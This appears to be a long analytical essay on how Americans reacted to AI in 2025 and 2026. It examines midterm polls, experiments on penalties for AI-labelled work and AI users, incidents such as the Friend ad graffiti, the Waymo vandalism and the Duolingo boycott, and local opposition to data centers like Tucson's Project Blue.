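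AI companies spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the midterms, which shows how much they feared regulation rather than how much voters cared about AI.

Shortly before the midterms, AI mattered to fewer adults' votes than the economy or health care. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that in AP-NORC's October poll of 1,119 adults, 85% counted the economy among the most important issues for their vote, 69% health care and 35% AI. In September, 64% had told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. The two polls suggest that at least about three in ten adults held that view but did not count AI among their most important voting issues. The 35% could also include people who wanted AI to develop faster, because the poll measured how important the issue was to people, not their position on it.

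EconoTimes also reports a Quinnipiac poll from late September in which 91% of adults considered guardrails on AI important. People can agree that something is important without weighing it against prices and health care, as they have to do when they vote. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026), a Pew report on 3,917 registered voters, found that 84% called the economy very important to their vote, 73% the future of democracy and 68% health care. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported a similar ranking from Gallup, with the economy, health care and the Iran war leading voters' priorities.

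Many people would also have found it hard to vote on AI, because they didn't agree on which party was better at handling it. Democrats led in the Fox News and Ipsos polls of 2026, though about half of Ipsos's respondents trusted neither party. In September, voters in a New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge (Rothschild 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, Axios). Each party was also divided on AI. Axios contrasted the socialist senator Bernie Sanders with Pennsylvania's Democratic governor Josh Shapiro, an AI supporter whose stance was softening, and the populist Steve Bannon with President Trump. A voter angry about AI would often have had to study individual candidates to know whom to vote for.

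The Associated Press surveyed about 80,000 people in all 50 states for the election. About four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). All other issues, including AI, accounted for the remaining three in ten or so.

Data centers mattered more to voters than AI itself. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that they were a major factor for over half of voters in its exit polls, though not the most important one. Gallup's October survey set a stricter test: 30% of registered voters called data-center construction "extremely important" to their vote for Congress, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran. A data center has a specific location and builder, it affects electricity bills, and local officials can refuse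 it. People can oppose one without having any view of chatbots, so these figures are only indirect evidence about AI.

Opposition to data centers also didn't necessarily change anyone's vote. In Ohio, where data centers were an issue in the Senate race, voters who opposed having one in their community backed the winner, Democrat Sherrod Brown, according to CBS News (2026). Nationally, most opponents voted for Democrats. But most Republicans also opposed a data center in their area, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

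## Experiments on AI-labelled work and on people who use AI

Polls and elections record what people think about AI after someone has raised the subject. Experiments can measure how people react to AI while they judge something else, such as a poem or a job candidate, without asking their opinion of AI. For example, researchers give everyone the same poem, tell a random half that ChatGPT wrote it and the other half that a poet did, and ask how good it is. The national polls on AI lacked this random split, which lets researchers attribute a gap in the ratings to the label if it is larger than chance would explain.

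### The same story under two names

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports the largest project of this kind, with 16 experiments and 27,491 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. In most of the experiments, people read a poem or short story that ChatGPT had written. The researchers told some readers that the author was AI and others that it was a person, usually "a participant in a prior study." In the early experiments, readers rated the text's quality, its creativity and their enjoyment of it from 1 to 7. In later ones, they mostly rated its appeal.

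*The authenticity penalty*, an article for publishers, reports the pooled results of the 16 experiments. The AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the experiments. At the average drop, a story rated 5 out of 7 when labelled as written by a person would be rated about 4.7 when labelled as written by AI.

Psychologists usually express such a gap as Cohen's d:

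d = (average rating with the human label − average rating with the AI label) / standard deviation of the ratings

Here d was 0.24, so the label lowered the average rating by about a quarter of the ordinary spread between readers' ratings, and readers' own tastes mattered far more. If you picked one reader at random from each group, the one who believed the author was human would give the higher rating about 57% of the time, assuming the ratings follow a bell curve. If the label had no effect, that figure would be 50%.

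The researchers then tried to make the penalty go away, mostly with methods that had reduced people's distrust of algorithms in other settings.

| What the researchers changed | What happened to the penalty |
|---|---|
| First-person or third-person narrator | No consistent change |
| Poem or prose, and the emotional tone | No consistent change |
| Human, animal, alien or robot characters | Smaller for aliens in one experiment, but not in the repeat |
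| Judging the text as art or on objective quality | No change |
| Articles about AI's abilities to read beforehand | No change |
| A name, a gender and a portrait for the AI | Larger in one experiment, unchanged in two repeats |
| AI as a tool in a human writer's hands | No reliable change |
| Prize-winning stories by people | The penalty remained |

For the test with prize-winning stories, the researchers used five winners of a writing competition from 2018 to 2022, which were presumably written without AI. They told some readers that AI had written the story, and others that a person had written it using AI. The two labels lowered a story's appeal by almost the same amount, 0.393 and 0.390 on the rating scale.

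Readers who saw the AI label also found the writing less authentic. In the experiments that measured this, lower authenticity accounted for 0.292 of a total penalty of 0.327, and the remaining 0.035 could be due to chance. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the penalty itself, because the researchers randomly assigned the labels but not readers' feelings of authenticity. A reader who dislikes AI may rate a story lower on both scales.

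### Is it a penalty for AI or a bonus for people?

*Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023) reported no effect of the AI label in its first experiment, in which 1,383 people read short fiction and nonfiction by ChatGPT. That sample was easily large enough to detect an effect of d = 0.24. The team later left this experiment out of the 16 they pooled because half of its texts were nonfiction, but including it made little difference to the pooled result. The paper's second experiment, on poems, found penalties of 0.14 to 0.18 standard deviations.

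*Know Your Author* (2026) describes a smaller test on short fiction. Stories averaged 4.72 with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no label, and chance could explain all of these differences. But the study had only about 250 readers, or roughly 85 per group, so the margin of error for d was about 1.96 × √(2/85), or 0.30. The gap between the human and AI labels was a d of about 0.14, which is compatible with either no penalty or one of 0.24.

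Raj and colleagues compared an AI label with a human one, so the gap could come from readers rating AI work lower, rating human work higher, or both. Rating human work higher because people made it isn't hostility to AI. In *Know Your Author*, unlabelled stories scored lowest, but they should have scored about as well as stories with a human label if readers were only marking AI down. Those differences are too uncertain to settle the question, but they are a reason to be careful about calling the gap a "penalty" for AI.

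The label also matters outside literature. In an experiment described in Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work*, American and Dutch participants rated identical advertising slogans less creative and less persuasive, and were less likely to offer a slogan of their own, when they believed AI rather than a marketing professional had written them. Dejan's *Anti-AI sentiment attaches to visible AI*, a marketing firm's review of the research, cites a 2024 study in which adding the word "AI" to a product description made American adults less inclined to buy in every product category tested.

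### When readers don't know who wrote it

All of these experiments keep the work the same, so they can't show how good AI's work is. Researchers test that with blind comparisons, in which people choose between human and AI work without knowing which is which.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports an experiment with 516 college-educated readers and 28 people with graduate training in creative writing. When the AI models were given only instructions and examples, the general readers had a modest preference for the AI excerpts on writing quality, choosing them in 50% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the model. The trained writers strongly preferred the human text. The general readers barely agreed with one another, scoring 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

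In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), participants chose between a story by a person and one by OpenAI's GPT-4. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw labels the researchers had swapped. People chose the AI story more often when it was credited to a person than when it was correctly labelled. The labels swayed AI models given the same task even more, so a bias toward work credited to people evidently doesn't require anger at machines.

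The same seems true of music. Dejan summarizes experiments with pop and electronic songs in which listeners rated the AI-generated ones higher than the human ones. Once they learned where the songs came from, they were less keen to hear them again or pay for them, especially the pop listeners.

These results suggest that people care who made a story or song as well as how it reads or sounds. An AI company could take them as proof that the public likes AI as long as nobody mentions it, but people may feel misled when a company hides a work's origin, and hiding it would not change their opinion of AI.

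### How people judge colleagues who use AI

The second group of experiments varies what participants know about a person. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four such experiments with 4,439 participants, and *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes each one.

In the first experiment, 497 people imagined using either an AI tool or an ordinary software dashboard at work. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and coworkers to see them as lazier, more replaceable, less competent and less diligent. They also said they would be less willing to tell anyone about it.

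The second experiment tested whether such fears were justified. About 1,200 people read short descriptions of employees who had received help from AI, from another source such as a coworker, or from nobody. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than the other two groups. The gap between AI users and employees who got other help shows that people were reacting to the AI and not just to someone needing help. The result held across 384 versions of the description, which varied the employee's age, gender and occupation.

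In the third experiment, 801 people completed a visual task and reported how often they used AI. Another 1,718 then acted as managers and chose between a candidate who used AI every day and one who never did, knowing that their own pay depended on the candidate's performance. Managers who didn't use AI tended to choose the candidate who didn't, while frequent users leaned toward the daily user. Both groups may have expected candidates like themselves to do better, so this choice is weak evidence of ill will.

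In the fourth experiment, which had 1,006 participants, the penalty disappeared when the work suited AI. Participants who didn't use AI thought AI users were lazier and a worse fit for the job, especially for manual tasks such as writing notes by hand. For sending personalized emails, participants rated AI users slightly higher than people who used traditional software. *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, adds that the bias also disappears when the people judging use AI frequently.

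That would suggest the social penalty will shrink as more Americans use AI, but another team found otherwise. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* describes research by Schilke and Reimann in which clients trusted graphic designers 20% less after learning that they used AI, and investors trusted firms 18% less when their ads disclosed AI use. People who knew AI well and used it frequently also lost trust. The two teams measured different things, which may explain the conflict. Frequent users have reason to know that using AI isn't lazy, but may still wonder what they are paying a designer for.

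In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), reviewers of identical computer code rated the engineer's competence 9% lower when they believed the engineer had used AI. The drop was bigger for women and older workers, whereas Reif and colleagues found no difference by age or gender.

Workers seem to expect to be judged harshly for using AI. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment in which workers relied less on AI when the HR manager evaluating them could see how much they used it. When the same workers then ranked others, they too marked down heavy AI users. A worker whose answers were 10 percentage points less accurate could still get a better ranking by relying less on AI.

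### Paying to punish an AI user

Raters lose nothing by giving low ratings. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) tested whether people would give up money to hurt someone who had used AI. Their participants were British, so the results are only indirect evidence about Americans.

In the first phase, people counted emojis in five grids and earned 20p for each correct count. Some could press a button to see a language model's answer, which was always right. In the second phase, 491 other people each received 40p. They could keep the money or spend some to reduce a first-phase worker's £1 bonus by 5p for every penny spent. They gained nothing by spending it.

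On average, participants spent about 7p each to destroy 36% of the bonus of workers who had used the model for every grid. The more a worker had used the model, the more of the bonus they destroyed. They also destroyed more when a worker only claimed not to have used it than when the worker's record confirmed this.

This is the closest any of these experiments comes to a hostile act, but AI may not be the whole reason for it. Some people in such games destroy others' money with no motive. The workers had also been paid for counting that a button did for them, and participants may have been punishing what they saw as cheating. The researchers didn't test how people would treat someone who had copied the answers from a friend. Participants also decided on 13 cases that differed mainly in how much the worker had used the model, which probably encouraged them to punish heavier use more.

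### Who took part, and when

Most participants in these studies were paid online volunteers, so the samples have the faults of any opt-in sample. Random assignment keeps the comparison between labels fair, because the same kinds of people see both, but the penalty in the whole country could be larger or smaller. In 15 of the 16 experiments by Raj and colleagues, the participants' average age was under 40. Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, notes that they were probably more comfortable with technology than most people. That may matter less than it seems, since the researchers found no consistent link between the penalty and a reader's familiarity with AI.

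A lower mark for a poem is also a long way from hostility. Someone can give a story 4.7 instead of 5 and go back to using ChatGPT that afternoon, and nothing in the rating suggests that they would join a boycott over AI-made advertising. Raj and colleagues did once ask readers to back their opinion with money, by offering 864 of them the chance to give up a 10-cent bonus to read another piece. The AI label made no detectable difference to how many accepted. (It hadn't reliably lowered the story's ratings in that experiment either, so the test was a weak one.)

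The writing experiments ended in June 2024, so they offer limited evidence about 2025. They do show that readers were already marking down AI-labelled work before the year of the reported backlash. The penalty held steady over the 15 months of the experiments, much as the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI did in Pew's surveys from 2023 on. Whether the penalty has changed since is an open question, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. Researchers could find out by giving the same stories and labels to new readers each year.

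## Incidents, insults and boycotts reported in 2025

The penalties in those experiments were small and private, such as a lower mark for a story or a few pence taken from a stranger. In 2025 reporters also described Americans who showed their dislike in public by shouting at robots, writing on advertisements, burning cars or swearing off an app. A single well-documented case proves that a behavior exists, and it often includes details that a percentage leaves out, such as how angry people were, what they did and the reasons they gave. But judging how many others agreed with them takes an outside measure, such as sales, user numbers or a count of the people involved.

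### "Clanker" and "slop"

"Clanker" is an insult for a robot, a chatbot or anything else that uses AI, according to Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2025). It comes from Star Wars, where characters use it for robots because of the noise they make, and Axios' *Clankers* (2025) traced it to a 2005 video game. It spread on TikTok and Instagram in the summer of 2025. Michigan Public's *It's 2025, the year we decided we need a widespread slur* (2025), an NPR report, describes a popular video from July in which a man and a woman shout the word at a delivery robot as they drive past.

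Much of the rest was comedy. In a sketch with more than 7.7 million views, a TikTok user plays a father in 2044 who coughs "clanker" into his fist when his daughter brings home a robot boyfriend. Other people filmed themselves apologizing to future robot rulers for using the word. These jokes imitate racism and the way families talk about outsiders, and a person can laugh at them without disliking AI. Adam Aleksic, a linguist who makes videos about slang, told NPR that people who use the insult treat robots as more human than they are.

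Aleksic also thought the word met a need. He remembered posts from January in which people asked for a slur for AI, months before this one caught on, and he connected its success to fears about jobs. A more ordinary complaint was about customer service. Axios found a post on X about a "clanker" answering a service call that drew more than 200,000 likes. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, used the word to promote a bill that would let callers reach a human being. But callers hated automated phone menus long before ChatGPT, so some of that approval had little to do with new technology. Liking a post also takes little effort, and the total doesn't separate angry users from amused ones, or Americans from anyone else.

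Axios called the insult a niche phenomenon and doubted that it was a "slur", citing the linguist Geoffrey Nunberg, who kept that term for words that disparage people for traits such as race or religion. Some of the year's other slang did target people. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists "AI bros" for those who promote AI and "cogsucker" for those attached to chatbots. Insults like these are closer to hostility between people than shouting at a delivery robot is.

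Merriam-Webster's editors chose "slop," an insult for what AI produces, as their word of the year and defined it as low-quality digital content, usually made in quantity with AI. Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025) describes the word's tone as "less fearful, more mocking" and notes that people were annoyed by slop but also "ate it up."

Furman (2025) reports in *Merriam-Webster's word of the year for 2025 is AI 'slop'* (Associated Press) that Merriam-Webster's editors look at which words have risen in searches and use, then agree on the one that best represents the year. Searches for "conclave" rose sharply after Pope Francis died, but the company's president, Greg Barlow, described that word as tied to a single event. Barlow took the searches for "slop" as a sign that people want things that are genuine. But people may simply have looked up the word because they had seen it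 somewhere and weren't sure what it meant. The searches are good evidence that the word was spreading, but much weaker evidence of what the searchers thought of AI.

### The Friend advertisements

Friend is a $129 pendant that listens to its wearer's conversations and acts as an AI companion. Its ad campaign reached New York on August 25, 2025, with slogans such as "I'll never bail on our dinner plans." According to Dupré's *New Yorkers Are Defacing This AI Startup's Million-Dollar Ad Campaign*, the company bought more than 11,000 ads in subway cars, 1,000 platform posters and 130 street-level panels. Riders soon wrote on the ads and tore some down.

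The graffiti on subway ads for the Friend AI necklace shows objections that no pollster prompted. *A debate about AI plays out on New York City's subway walls* (2025), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, quotes a plea to "make a real friend" and the message "AI is burning the world around you." *People destroyed the 'friend.com' AI necklace ads with graffiti* (Roytburg, 2025) quotes "Surveillance capitalism" and describes a warning that AI would encourage suicide if asked. Several of these messages object to a machine that poses as a friend or listens all day, and Adam Alter, a marketing professor at New York University, thought the product's name was a large part of the problem. Someone who accepts AI in weather forecasting could have written any of them, and Pew had found that many people accept AI for some uses but not others.

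Friend's founder, Avi Schiffmann, welcomed the reaction. He told Roytburg that he had left the white space on purpose and that the vandalism was part of the plan. He told The Atlantic, as quoted in Futurism's *I'm 22 and This Is Deep*, "The picture of the billboard is the billboard," meaning that photographs of the ads mattered more than the ads themselves. He denied that the company had written any of the graffiti.

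The founder may not have planned all this. He told The New York Times that the backlash was "a side effect of doing big things," which is different from saying he intended it, and now that his posters are notorious he has good reason to say he did. He had some warning, because viewers of the product's 2024 launch video had compared it to the dystopian series *Black Mirror*. A mostly blank poster with a needy slogan also invites a reply, so the amount of graffiti partly reflects the design.

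None of these reports includes a count of the defaced ads. If vandals wrote on one in ten of the 11,000 ads in subway cars, and a different person marked each one, that would be 1,100 people, or about one in 7,700 of New York's 8.5 million residents. The newspaper photographs could have looked the same with ten times as many vandals or a tenth as many.

Sales figures are also inconclusive. Schiffmann reported that Friend had sold about 3,000 pendants by the start of October and about 3,100 a week later. That is poor for a campaign that cost roughly $1 million, but there is no earlier figure for comparison. Other AI gadgets, such as Humane's AI Pin and Rabbit's R1, had flopped before Friend's posters went up, and a Fortune reporter who tried Friend found that it lagged, forgot things and disconnected.

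A website that let visitors spray digital paint on a copy of the ad collected nearly 6,000 submissions in less than a week. Its creator, Marc Mueller, told The New York Times that the first visitors came mostly from the technology world and split about evenly for and against, but that negative messages dominated once the site became better known. This fits the gap Pew found between AI experts and everyone else, but it is only a hint about who was angry, because it is one man's impression of a site that appeals most to people who want to vandalize something. Mueller also noticed a group who simply enjoyed the affair as performance art.

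### Burning cars in Los Angeles

In early June 2025, crowds in Los Angeles protested against raids by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). During the protests, people smashed, spray-painted and burned several driverless taxis belonging to Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo told the local news organization LAist that vandals had damaged five cars, while Mathews (2025) reported at least six in *At least 6 Waymo autonomous vehicles have been vandalized amid anti-ICE protests*. Photographs of the fires became some of the best-known images of the protests.

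The slogans on the vandalized Waymo cars in Los Angeles were about ICE, although the photographs alone could suggest a protest against machines. *Why Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Became a Target of Protesters in Los Angeles* (de Guzman and Sutherland, 2025) gives several explanations. The Wall Street Journal reported that the vandals partly wanted to block traffic. Some people on social media saw the cars as part of police surveillance, because they carry cameras and Los Angeles police had used footage from one in an earlier investigation. Activists also argued that burning a car with no driver hurts nobody, and one accused Waymo of giving politicians an excuse to cut public transit.

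Waymo said it believed its cars were attacked only because they were in the area. The company had an interest in that explanation because it has to leave its cars on the street, but people also burned Lime rental scooters, which supports the explanation somewhat. However, the Los Angeles Times reported that protesters walked up to a parked row of Waymo cars and attacked them. The protesters probably chose the cars deliberately, but the cars' cameras, their cost and their empty driver's seats explain that choice at least as well as dislike of AI does.

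Vandals had attacked Waymo cars before, outside any immigration protest. People set one on fire in San Francisco in February 2024 and tore another apart in Los Angeles in January 2025. KQED's podcast episode *Waymo robotaxis are everywhere* links such vandalism to a shared anxiety about AI. But a few people can account for many incidents. In July 2024, authorities charged one man with slashing the tires of 17 Waymo cars in San Francisco, nearly three times the number damaged in the Los Angeles protests. In August 2025, the San Francisco District Attorney's Office announced four vandalism charges against another man (*Man Charged in Connection with Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles*).

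Waymo passed 10 million total paid rides near the end of May 2025, so many people were willing to pay for a driverless taxi. But in a national survey earlier that year, six in ten U.S. drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle, and the share enthusiastic about the technology's development had fallen from 18% in 2022 to 13%. These findings are compatible because the rides took place in a handful of cities, while the survey covered the whole country. Neither is much evidence about arson, since most people who are afraid of a self-driving car simply don't ride in one.

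### The Duolingo boycott

In April 2025 Luis von Ahn, chief executive of the language-learning app Duolingo, published a memo saying the company would be "AI-first." Duolingo would stop using contractors for work that AI could handle, use AI in hiring decisions, and let teams add staff only if they could not automate more of their work. He wrote that he would accept "occasional small hits on quality" to move faster. Customer Experience Dive (2025) reported that users promised on social media to boycott the company.

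During the backlash, the software developer Willison (2025), in *26th May 2025*, could not tell how much the anger on TikTok threatened the business and how much of it came from a loud minority. Von Ahn thought it serious enough to post a second memo denying that AI would replace employees. By August he had told The New York Times that he had not given enough context and that Duolingo had never laid off a full-time employee, according to Coacci (2025), in *Duolingo CEO admits his controversial AI memo ‘did not give enough context’*. That assurance did not cover the contractors, whom the first memo had proposed to do without.

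The table shows what happened next to Duolingo's user numbers. The figures for the second quarters of 2024 and 2025 come from the company's *Form 8-K* (2025), a report to the government's securities regulator. The fourth-quarter 2025 figures come from a later article in Customer Experience Dive, and the 2026 figures come from Sriram, a Reuters reporter. The last column gives the difference from a year earlier, calculated from the other two columns where the earlier figure is missing.

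| Quarter | Daily users | Growth over a year | Daily users added in that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2024 | 34.1 million | 59% | about 12.7 million |
| April–June 2025 | 47.7 million | 40% | 13.6 million |
| October–December 2025 | 52.7 million | 30% | about 12.2 million |
| April–June 2026 | 58.7 million | 23% | 11.0 million |

The growth rate fell sharply, but that column alone doesn't show that the boycott was the cause, because a growth rate falls whenever a company adds the same number of people to a larger base. In the year that ended with the backlash, Duolingo added more daily users than in the year before, and its paying subscribers increased by 37%. Additions then fell modestly.

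Even a large boycott could barely show in these figures. One percentage point of growth in the spring of 2025 equaled about 341,000 daily users (0.01 × 34.1 million). If the memo reduced growth by two points, some 680,000 people stayed away, which would be a very large boycott but would lower the total by only about 1.4%. Von Ahn told investors that his comments had dampened growth, and Customer Experience Dive put the 40% at the low end of what the company had expected. He was well placed to know, but he may also have found an embarrassing memo easier to explain to investors than a product that was running out of new customers. By the time Duolingo reported its results for late 2025, the remedy he described was a better free version of the app, so he evidently didn't think the memo was the only problem.

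The figures have two other weaknesses as a test of American opinion. Duolingo averages its daily users over the whole quarter, which began before the memo was published. It also counts users worldwide, and more than half of its sales come from outside the United States, so growth elsewhere could have hidden a noticeable loss of American users.

### The threat against OpenAI

On November 21, 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices. According to an internal chat message reported in WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, a man once associated with the activist group Stop AI had expressed interest in physically harming employees. Shortly before 11 a.m., police had received an emergency call about a man allegedly making threats near the offices. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* adds that he may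 have tried to acquire weapons.

These are allegations, and the public evidence of what the man intended came largely from the company. The lockdown is well documented and shows that OpenAI took the threat seriously. A Techdirt article that openly criticizes people who warn that AI could wipe out humanity quotes earlier statements in which the man predicted that OpenAI would kill everyone on earth. His reported motive was therefore very different from everyday complaints about jobs, AI slop and phone menus.

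Techdirt blames the warnings for his radicalization. But the Reuters poll of August 2025 implies that roughly 150 million adults believe in some such danger. If the belief alone led people to make threats, they would probably have caused more than one office lockdown. Something else about the man or his circumstances must have mattered, and we can't tell what it was from one case.

### At work, in class and at home

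Most reports from everyday settings are less dramatic. Merriam-Webster's list of slop includes "workslop," AI-made reports that waste coworkers' time. Axios mentions people who suspect their dating-app matches of using AI to write replies. For a class project at the City University of New York, students Alkiswani, Ortiz and Hall made a poster parodying the Friend ads and invited people to deface it. They had found the originals too cheerful and eager to help, and then unsettling.

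Schiffmann told Roytburg that a journalist's husband had smashed her Friend pendant, erasing its memories. He told the story to show how well the device protects its data, and did not say whether the husband was angry, jealous or just testing the claim.

Reports from workplaces often describe resentment of managers. In a comment on *I love AI. Why doesn't everyone?*, an essay on the economics blog Noahpinion, one reader says they don't hate AI, but they hate that companies, including their own employer, order staff to use it without thinking it through. A survey that asked this reader about "AI" might record a negative answer that was about their employer's conduct.

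Technology workers share some of that resentment, according to *The Majority AI View* (Dash, 2025), an essay published in October. Dash, a longtime technology entrepreneur and writer, argues that most engineers and product managers hold a moderate opinion that outsiders rarely hear. They find large language models useful but think companies overhype them, force them on everyone and ignore valid criticism. Dash wants people to treat AI as a normal technology. He writes that workers keep quiet because they fear for their careers after years of layoffs.

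If he is right, the usual picture of enthusiastic insiders and frightened outsiders exists partly because some people feel freer to talk than others. But Dash's evidence is thin. He reports that "virtually 100%" of the technology experts he talks to agree with him, and people tend to talk to those who share their opinions. Pew's comparison of experts with the public can't confirm or refute his claim, because Pew surveyed AI specialists, whereas Dash is describing the much larger group of people who build other software. An anonymous survey of that group could test his claim.

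The fear he describes has some basis. Coacci reports that the software company IgniteTech laid off about 80% of its staff because they weren't adapting to AI fast enough, and that its chief executive would do it again. Von Ahn's remark that Duolingo's staff had not objected to the memo is therefore weak evidence that they agreed with it, since those who disagreed might have stayed silent after the company announced it would hire only where AI can't do more.

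### How cases reach the reader

Every case here passed through several filters before a reader heard of it. Somebody had to film or photograph the event, other people had to share it, and an editor had to find it striking. The number of stories is therefore

stories = incidents × share of incidents that reporters cover

and either factor can rise on its own. Suppose 100 people a month insult, scratch or smash something because it uses AI, and newspapers cover two of those cases. If editors decide that an AI backlash is under way and start covering ten, readers will see five times as many stories about the same amount of hostility. The opposite can happen too, since hostility could grow in offices and living rooms where nobody is filming.

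News outlets rarely report events without conflict. An average of 47.7 million people used Duolingo each day in the spring of 2025, but routine use of the app is not news. Some of the people involved in these incidents also want coverage. Schiffmann bragged of having "purchased the zeitgeist," and his post about the campaign got more than 25 million views. Waymo wanted to avoid coverage, and stressed that its burned cars were there by chance.

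The Noahpinion essay describes the stream of ridicule its author received after praising AI on social media. The author would normally have dismissed such replies as unrepresentative, but decided that they were close to mainstream opinion because surveys show that Americans are negative about AI. Those surveys show that worry is widespread, but not that worried people would mock a stranger for liking a chatbot. Replies are also a skewed sample, since they come mostly from people with something sharp to add.

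News stories that pair a vivid incident with a poll can give the wrong impression of when opinion changed. Axios followed its examples of "clanker" jokes with Pew's tracker and noted that concern about AI had grown since 2021. A reader could easily conclude that concern rose in the same summer as the jokes, but the tracker had been flat since 2023, two years before the word spread.

The later event writers most often add to the list is the booing of commencement speakers in May 2026. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* opens with Gloria Caulfield, a real estate executive whose audience booed when she called AI the next industrial revolution. The Star's *From graduation boos to voter unease*, a reprinted AFP article, describes the boos for Eric Schmidt at the University of Arizona and for the record executive Scott Borchetta at Middle Tennessee State University. It also covers local votes against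 data centers, a firebomb thrown at Sam Altman's home and shots fired at the door of an Indiana councilman who had supported a data center. These acts came from different people with different grievances, very few of whom were violent.

The graduates may have been objecting partly to the advice. Many were looking for a first job when Schmidt urged them not to be afraid and Borchetta told them to make AI work for them. Neither article gives the number of speakers who praised AI that month and received polite applause.

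The video of graduates booing a speaker is consistent with the survey results. That spring, Gallup found that 31% of young people were angry about AI. At that rate, a graduating class of 5,000 would include about 1,550 angry people, enough to drown out a speaker. Even if the other 3,450 sat in silence, the video would still sound as if the whole class was booing.

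## Local opposition to data centers

Residents who went to town meetings and helped stop or slow data centers worth many billions of dollars cost the AI industry more in 2025 than any other opponents did. Booing a speaker or writing on a poster costs an AI company very little.

Data centers run email, online banking and streaming video as well as chatbots, so a data center isn't always an AI project. The AI boom has made the new ones much bigger. According to a Reddit post quoted in *The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, 2026), an 800-megawatt campus planned for Independence, Missouri, would need nearly five times as much power as all the city's homes, businesses and municipal buildings.

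Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which the operator has to remove. Evaporative cooling uses up water because the heat leaves as vapor. A closed loop reuses the same water but usually takes more electricity, so a developer who responds to complaints about water use can worsen complaints about power use.

Residents also fear that the utility will build new lines and power plants for the data center and charge all its customers for them. Other common objections are noise from cooling systems and generators, the loss of farmland or open space, and falling property values. Supporters point to construction jobs, investment and property tax revenue. In a 2026 Pew survey cited by Koyama and colleagues, 38% of Americans said data centers raise home energy costs, while 6% saw a positive effect. For the environment, 39% saw a negative effect and 4% a positive one. On each question, more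 than half of respondents took neither side.

### How residents stop a project

Most large projects need local permission. In September 2025, for example, the city council of Harwood, North Dakota, rezoned 320 acres from agricultural to light industrial use so that Applied Digital could build a data center. Typically, a planning commission studies such a request and makes a recommendation, and then an elected council or county board votes on it. Opponents can speak at the hearings and vote against those officials at the next election.

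Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* describes how local opposition has worked in several places. In Chesterton, Indiana, the developer withdrew a $1.3 billion plan after the town council began to reconsider its scale and location. Officials in Peculiar, Missouri, removed data centers from the town's zoning ordinance. Voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials who had supported a project, and the new board canceled it. In Prince William County, Virginia, opponents lost the zoning vote and went to court.

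Most of the groups behind these campaigns are small and informal. They tend to form around a single project and organize through social media, online petitions and word of mouth. A Facebook group started by a few neighbors could count as one. Local chapters of national organizations such as the Sierra Club often join in and bring staff and lawyers.

### Tucson's Project Blue

Project Blue was a $3.6 billion plan by the developer Beale Infrastructure to build a data center campus on 290 acres outside Tucson, Arizona. Local reporters linked it to Amazon. Pima County owned the land and approved its rezoning in June 2025. According to the City of Tucson's *Project Blue*, the county agreed on June 17 to sell the site to Beale on condition that Tucson annex it. Beale wanted the annexation so the campus could use city water.

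In return, the developer promised to cool the campus with reclaimed water, spend $100 million on expanding the city's reclaimed water system and replace all the water it used. Western Water's *Tucson rejects $3.6B data center proposal* (2025) reports that the developer also promised 3,000 construction jobs and 180 permanent ones, which works out to $20 million of investment for each permanent job.

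The No Desert Data Center Coalition spent weeks criticizing the project's water use and secrecy. Non-disclosure agreements connected with the project had become an issue in county politics. The local utility, Tucson Electric Power, had asked for a 14% rate increase earlier that year, so residents had reason to wonder who would pay for the extra power. The city held a public meeting on August 4, where the utility presented its clean energy plans.

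Two days later the mayor and council voted 7–0 to end negotiations. Tucson Agenda's *RIP Project Blue* reports that more than 100 residents, many in red, cheered the decision, which also canceled an annexation hearing planned for August 19. The council then began work on rules for large water users and new zoning for data centers. AZ Luminaria (2025) quotes the mayor and three council members, who explained their decision by citing water, secrecy, electricity costs and area residents' wishes, and did not mention AI.

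The vote did not end the project, because Tucson controlled only the annexation and the county's zoning already allowed data centers on the site. To build there, Beale needed the county to drop the annexation condition, and it needed a way to cool the computers without city water. According to New Project Media's *Tucson, AZ ends USD 3.6bn AWS-linked Project Blue, plans new regulations*, council member Nikki Lee said Beale also had backup sites in the area and that the vote "removes us from the process entirely." Mayor Regina Romero warned the cheering opponents that the project could go ahead outside the city's jurisdiction.

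### Counting the projects

Most press reports on the size of the opposition use figures from Data Center Watch, a project of the consulting firm 10a Labs. The firm helps clients judge the political risks to large data center projects and sells detailed versions of its reports, so it gains if the risk looks large. It does publish its definitions and some of the figures' limitations.

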